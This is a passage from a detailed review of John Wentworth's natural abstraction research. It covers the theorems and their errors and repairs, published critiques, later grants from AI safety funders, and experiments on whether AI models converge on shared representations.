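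This is much closer to the original question than anything from 2021, because it describes when a human concept must have a counterpart in another mind's model. But it applies only when natural latents exist, which they don't always, and when Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observations and make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier found that the guarantee can fail when the agents agree only approximately, because mixing in a tiny amount of a different distribution can change the latents a great deal. This is a serious limitation, because a person and an AI system will never make exactly the same predictions.

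### Errors and repairs

Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of redundancy. In the "deterministic" version given above, each observation must nearly determine the latent's value. In the weaker "stochastic" version, each observation only has to provide about as much information about the latent as all the observations together. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees. In a post introducing their 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, they described an earlier version as "mediocre", mainly because it relied on stochastic latents.

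In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a comparable deterministic one does too. Nobody else had proved this by August, when they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work to build on it.

The proof relied on a result Wentworth and Lorell had published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that if X₁ and X₂ contain nearly the same information about a latent, and the latent is replaced with a new one drawn using only X₁, the redundancy error can grow at most ninefold. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where it grew more than tenfold, and then cases where it could grow without limit. Their counterexamples exposed an error in Wentworth and Lorell's proof of this bound, which shrank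 the differences between certain probabilities to make a simple approximation valid. This also shrank the probabilities themselves, so the *relative* differences never became small.

Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the mistake and posted updates as they looked for a way around it. At one point they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, but this was too pessimistic. On 31 October, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved a replacement that measures error differently. With the old measure, an outcome could be very rare under one distribution and common under the other without adding much to the error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises such mismatches in both directions, and the new errors under it are at most five times the sum of the old ones. Lorell wasn't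 sure whether the whole theory should switch to this measure.

Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the invalid step in the larger proof, and a new proof didn't appear until August 2026. For the ten months before that, they had no proof that the convenient definition covered the cases they were likely to find in data. The translation theorem was unaffected because its proof doesn't use the resampling result.

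### The plan, and the program

Since December 2021, Wentworth has published a yearly post called *The Plan* on his strategy. In *The Plan* (2023), he hoped to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably, find a good target among them, and redirect the system's own search process towards it. The later updates keep that strategy but also describe how hard it has been to apply the theory.

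Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor. They wanted to find natural latents inside an image-generating network and let users change them, for example by moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and in *The Plan* (2024) Wentworth called the project a "pretty major mistake" because they had also learned very little from the failure. He told a reader that an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had gone about equally well, but back then he had been satisfied if *anything* in the picture moved in a natural way. Several weeks on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

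Wentworth still thought two people had taken the theory far beyond what he would have expected in 2020. But he wrote that the "empirical feedback engine" wasn't really running yet, five years after one was proposed in the first grant. His estimate of the chance that AI turns out well had fallen below 50%, mainly because he no longer hoped the wider field would soon settle on a shared approach.

By the time of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell were looking for the next idea after natural latents. Wentworth counted the Telephone Theorem among the pieces already in place to some extent, and listed what was missing. For example, natural latents might show that temperature and pressure belong in a law about gases, but not what the law is. He also had no general method for deriving such laws efficiently from low-level details, or for generating realistic details from a summary.

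Wentworth doesn't appear to have built the program that seemed very close in 2021, which would have had to solve part of this problem. Neither of the last two updates mentions a working version. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which he wrote with Lorell, describes a way to calculate natural latents, but the method starts from the full probability distribution over the observations. For a realistic simulation, that distribution is the same enormous table that made the chair example intractable in 2021.

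## What outside reviewers, later funders and other experiments found

In 2021 the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere looked into what had become of the LTFF's grantees from November 2018 and April 2019. His review is the closest thing to an outside audit of the fund's grants, but it doesn't cover Wentworth, who got his first grant in November 2019.

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and deliberately kept the work quick. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable. Of 23 grants worth $803,650, he thought six had gone better than expected, five had gone about as well as expected, three had gone less well than hoped, and three had failed. He found too little information to judge the other six. By his ratings, 11 grants went at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the 23 and 65% of the 17 he could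 judge. He left out five more grants because of conflicts of interest.

Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better, which is encouraging for Wentworth's later grants. But Sempere also told a commenter that the researchers who did badly seemed to have had less well-defined plans, which is a worse sign for a grant for "general research". By Sempere's standard, the second grant succeeded only if two theorems and a conjecture were about as valuable as the tools it was meant to pay for, and a web search can't establish whether they were.

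The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the review and raised the possibility of paying $2,000 for any evaluation that readers rated highly enough, regardless of its conclusions. No comparable review of the 2019–2021 grants seems to have followed. Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested Sempere's review, was a guest manager in the round that included Wentworth's second grant, according to the Long-Term Future Fund.

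Larks was a pseudonymous donor who compared AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. In the 2021 comparison, Larks called the LTFF's support for individual researchers extremely valuable and donated to the fund, despite finding its public disclosure weak that year. Larks wanted the fund to have enough money for skilled people to make a career out of its grants, which is close to Hubinger's idea of tenure. Larks was endorsing the funding of people like Wentworth, not the theory of abstraction, and had many conflicts of interest that couldn't be disclosed.

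### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, a detailed review of the mathematics. Wentworth replied point by point and accepted most of the technical objections.

The reviewers found that several of his key claims had no theorem behind them. Wentworth basically agreed, and said of one passage they quoted that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed that if only exactly matching quantities survive at a distance, there will be few of them, as in physics. By 2023 he thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". This was a big concession, because the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that the summaries are small.

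The reviewers also objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits, while people and machines form concepts from limited data. Wentworth agreed, and said he had been working on this for a couple of months. He defended his loose proofs, saying it was better to wait for the right formal definitions than to add the wrong ones for the sake of rigour. One reviewer was sympathetic, but thought that most of the work remained to be done and that Wentworth's posts gave the opposite impression. Wentworth admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

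Another objection was that the theory did not explain how a mind encodes its abstractions. Two computers might store the temperature of a room, one as a plain number and the other in encrypted form. They hold the same information, but a researcher looking inside would recognise it in only one. Wentworth again agreed, and said this was the main thing he had worked on over the past month.

Wentworth resisted more on the choice of variables. His definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts, so a different division might give different abstractions. He thought physics mostly determines which division to use, since nobody would sensibly define a variable that combines five distant patches of space. The reviewer replied that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the centre of mass depends on all the particles.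 This seems a good counterexample, at least to the simple version of Wentworth's answer.

The objection most relevant to the grants was the lack of experiments. Almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major test, and the reviewers suspected that researchers who studied trained networks directly were making faster progress. Wentworth said he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily evidence an outsider could assess. He thought it was still hard to know whether an experiment on the details was measuring the right thing.

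He gave a similar answer when they questioned whether alignment needs a theory of abstraction first. He thought people would see why it does only after repeatedly failing at the problems of agent foundations themselves. He may be right, but a funder or donor who hasn't done this has to rely on his judgment.

His later work has answered some of these objections. Its theorems about natural latents apply to finite systems and allow for approximation. The encoding problem remains, because the translation theorem guarantees that a function between two agents' latents exists, but that function could be far too complicated for anyone to find.

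### Soares's review

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, published a shorter review soon afterwards. He called his own review "half-assed" and thought the earlier one was better overall. He had questioned Wentworth at length, including during a journey together that airline problems stretched to about 36 hours.

The result he examined most closely starts with an infinite list of random variables. Someone picks one, erases its value, and draws a new value based on what the others imply about it, then repeats this with other variables. Let F(X) be all the information about the list that no single redraw can change. Wentworth claimed that once F(X) is known, any finite amount of information about the variables reveals less and less about those further down the list, and nothing in the limit. F(X) would then be the information that distant parts of the world share.

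A coin of unknown bias shows both the appeal and the problem. Redrawing one flip in an infinite series doesn't change the overall share of heads, so that share is part of F(X). It is also what the flips have in common.

The method finds the right answer for infinitely many flips, but it finds none when there are only ten. Suppose every bias was equally likely at first. Even if all ten flips are heads, a redrawn flip has a 1 in 11 chance of being tails. After enough redraws the flips can end up in any pattern, so F(X) contains nothing. But the flips do have something in common, because seeing one head raises the chance that the next flip is a head from 1/2 to 2/3.

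Soares found this out by constructing his own examples. Wentworth confirmed that the theorem needed infinitely many variables and that the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones. Soares wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows, so he considered the flaw fatal to the result as it stood, though he thought someone could plausibly repair it.

He also questioned the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, one of the two theorems from the 2021 project. In his notation, Θ is the information that makes distant parts of a system independent, and G is a small summary of what someone's observations reveal about Θ. For a gas, Θ could be the total energy, and G the estimate of it from the few molecules that hit a thermometer. The theorem assumes that G exists and derives the exponential form from that. Soares thought the hard part was explaining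 why such summaries exist at all. Wentworth had thought it was enough for Θ to be small. He conceded that the missing explanation was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he kept forgetting to distinguish Θ from G.

Soares had seen the same thing in Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because markets turn down certain gains. Suppose an alien offers a trade that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, then another that costs Bob $1 and gives Alice $3. The person who would lose from each trade refuses it, although Alice and Bob would each gain $2 if both trades went through. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would accept both, or agree in advance to compensate whoever lost. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation.

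Overall, Soares felt "a mix of hope, disappointment, and exasperation". He thought Wentworth regularly claimed more than his theorems supported. He offered the charitable reading that Wentworth meant them only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected it when he saw a draft. Soares was still enthusiastic about the research directions on balance. He expected many natural abstractions to exist, but thought a mind's architecture, training and goals would heavily influence which ones it used. If so, the convergence part of the hypothesis is mostly false.

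Soares's review is a problem for the fund's original case, which relied heavily on the opinions of MIRI researchers. Soares worked at MIRI and had hoped for a theory like this, so he didn't object to Wentworth's choice of problem. The managers couldn't have read either review before making the three grants, but they could have asked someone to check the theorems before the third, since Wentworth had posted them by September 2021.

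LessWrong users also assessed the 2021 posts in the site's annual review of older posts. The reviewer who couldn't tell what would count as success in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* also found the post hard for beginners to follow, and thought it should have been part of a longer post or a series. They wrote only a brief comment on the September update. These judgements are about how well Wentworth explained the project, and they add little to the two technical reviews.

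### Later funding

Funders went on supporting Wentworth, with much larger grants.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | LTFF | $180,000 | Applications of natural abstraction | One year |
| January 2024 | LTFF | $200,000 | Natural abstractions, with products as a source of feedback | One year |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $258,000 | General support of his research | Not stated |

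These grants total $638,000, more than five times the total of the first three. None of the funders published its reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* report (2023) lists the 2022 grant in one line of a table. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained about 15 of the fund's 327 grants in a copy of the report posted for discussion, but not Wentworth's. In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) described the results of a few grants they found interesting, and his wasn't among them.

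The January 2024 grant is the better sign of the fund's confidence, because money was tighter by then. The fund accepted 24% of the applications that passed its first screening in that period, compared with 50% in 2022 and early 2023. Wentworth's grants also rose from about $8,300 a month in late 2021 to $15,000 and then almost $16,700, but this is harder to interpret because some of the increase may reflect Habryka's pay policy. Habryka wrote in the 2023 report that he aimed to pay 30% less than industry, and thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover their extra costs.

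The products in the 2024 grant were meant to connect theory with practice. The image editor that Wentworth later called a major mistake was presumably one of them. With this grant, the fund was still paying for the feedback it had first funded in 2019.

By 2023 the managers also relied on Wentworth's judgment of other people. One of them, Thomas Larsen, was much more excited about a $167,480 grant to a team studying how to detect dishonesty in AI systems because Wentworth and another researcher had given the team strong references. The fund also gave $316,000 to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, when Wentworth was one of its seven mentors. It gave a further $26,342 to two people working on part of "selection theorems", another of his research ideas. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who later found the error in the resampling proof, also had support from the fund, but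 for other work.

The largest of the later grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, not the LTFF. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators estimated how much good extra money would do for each applicant. The fund used a program to combine their estimates, and Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, could then adjust the results. The main group of evaluators recommended $108,000 for Wentworth, a group focused on freedom recommended $120,000, and a group focused on fairness recommended nothing. Another $30,000 came from an average of everyone's estimates. His collaborator David Lorell got $230,000 in the same round.

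One critic from each of the two groups was involved with these funders. Lawrence Chan co-wrote the LTFF's 2024 report, and Soares was one of the six evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main group. Neither fund has published how they voted, or whether they took part in the decisions on Wentworth. But their colleagues could easily have heard the case against him, so the funders probably knew about it when they renewed his funding.

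The renewals were not fully independent of the original grants, because Habryka, who had recommended the first one, was still an LTFF manager, and Tallinn had been one of the LTFF's backers. A renewal also doesn't have to mean that the funder agrees with the research direction. Habryka strongly disagreed with Alexander Turner's research directions, but recommended $220,000 for him because he thought the work was good and had produced more insight than he expected. Similar reasoning may lie behind Wentworth's renewals, but the fund hasn't said so.

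### Experiments on shared representations

Other researchers have tested a claim close to the convergence part of the hypothesis. Much of this work concerns the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models grow, even when one model learns from images and another from text, because both learn the statistics of the same world.

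This is similar to Wentworth's claim but has a different origin. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces it to experiments on neural networks that began in 2015, four years before his first grant. The experiments also use standard measures of similarity instead of his definitions, so even a clear success would be little evidence of whether his theory had been worth funding.

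There are two common measures. Both start by giving two models the same set of items, such as pictures or sentences. The first, neighbour overlap, looks at which items each model places closest together. If a picture has ten nearest neighbours in each model and four are the same, the overlap is 0.4. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. If K and L are the two models' tables of similarities between every pair of items, adjusted so that their averages are zero, then

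CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is 1 when the tables match up to scale.

The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the hypothesis and proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" version, in which models converge only on which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain why in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a study of dozens of vision and language models. After calibration, which corrects for similarity expected by chance, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappears. They concluded that researchers had disagreed partly because some measures set stricter standards for a match than others.

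These results support both sides of the 2023 exchange. Lang, Chan and Jenner were right that researchers could study convergence in real models without waiting for Wentworth's theory. Wentworth's worry about measuring the wrong thing was also reasonable, because a trend that looked like evidence for convergence largely disappeared under a better analysis.

Similarity between models can also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The average CKA was 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for untrained models with random parameters, so training made the models less alike on this measure. A high score between two trained models may therefore mostly reflect their shared design. The same experiments suggested that models represent their inputs in similar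 ways but reason about them differently. This would be a mixed result for alignment, because concepts like "harm" probably depend on much more than how a model first processes a sentence.

Wentworth's hypothesis is about many kinds of mind, so comparisons between models with different designs are more informative. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Three read text in one direction, and the fourth, FLAN-T5, reads it in both. On one measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA), the three one-direction models were consistently closer to one another than to FLAN-T5, and design predicted similarity better than the developer or the source of the training data did. Another measure, neighbour overlap, did not show this division.

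The same experiment included a simple test of whether models group words by meaning. Three of the four models clearly grouped words on related topics, such as "doctor" and "hospital", but only one clearly grouped synonyms, such as "doctor" and "physician". If models stored the concept itself, synonyms should be easier to group than related words. The researchers thought most of the models had probably learned which words tend to appear together in their training text, but they didn't have enough data to be sure.

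*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing in the world. Both might have learned the same misleading correlation. In 2021 Wentworth planned to test convergence in a simulated world with known abstractions, which would have helped with this problem, but none of these experiments took that approach.
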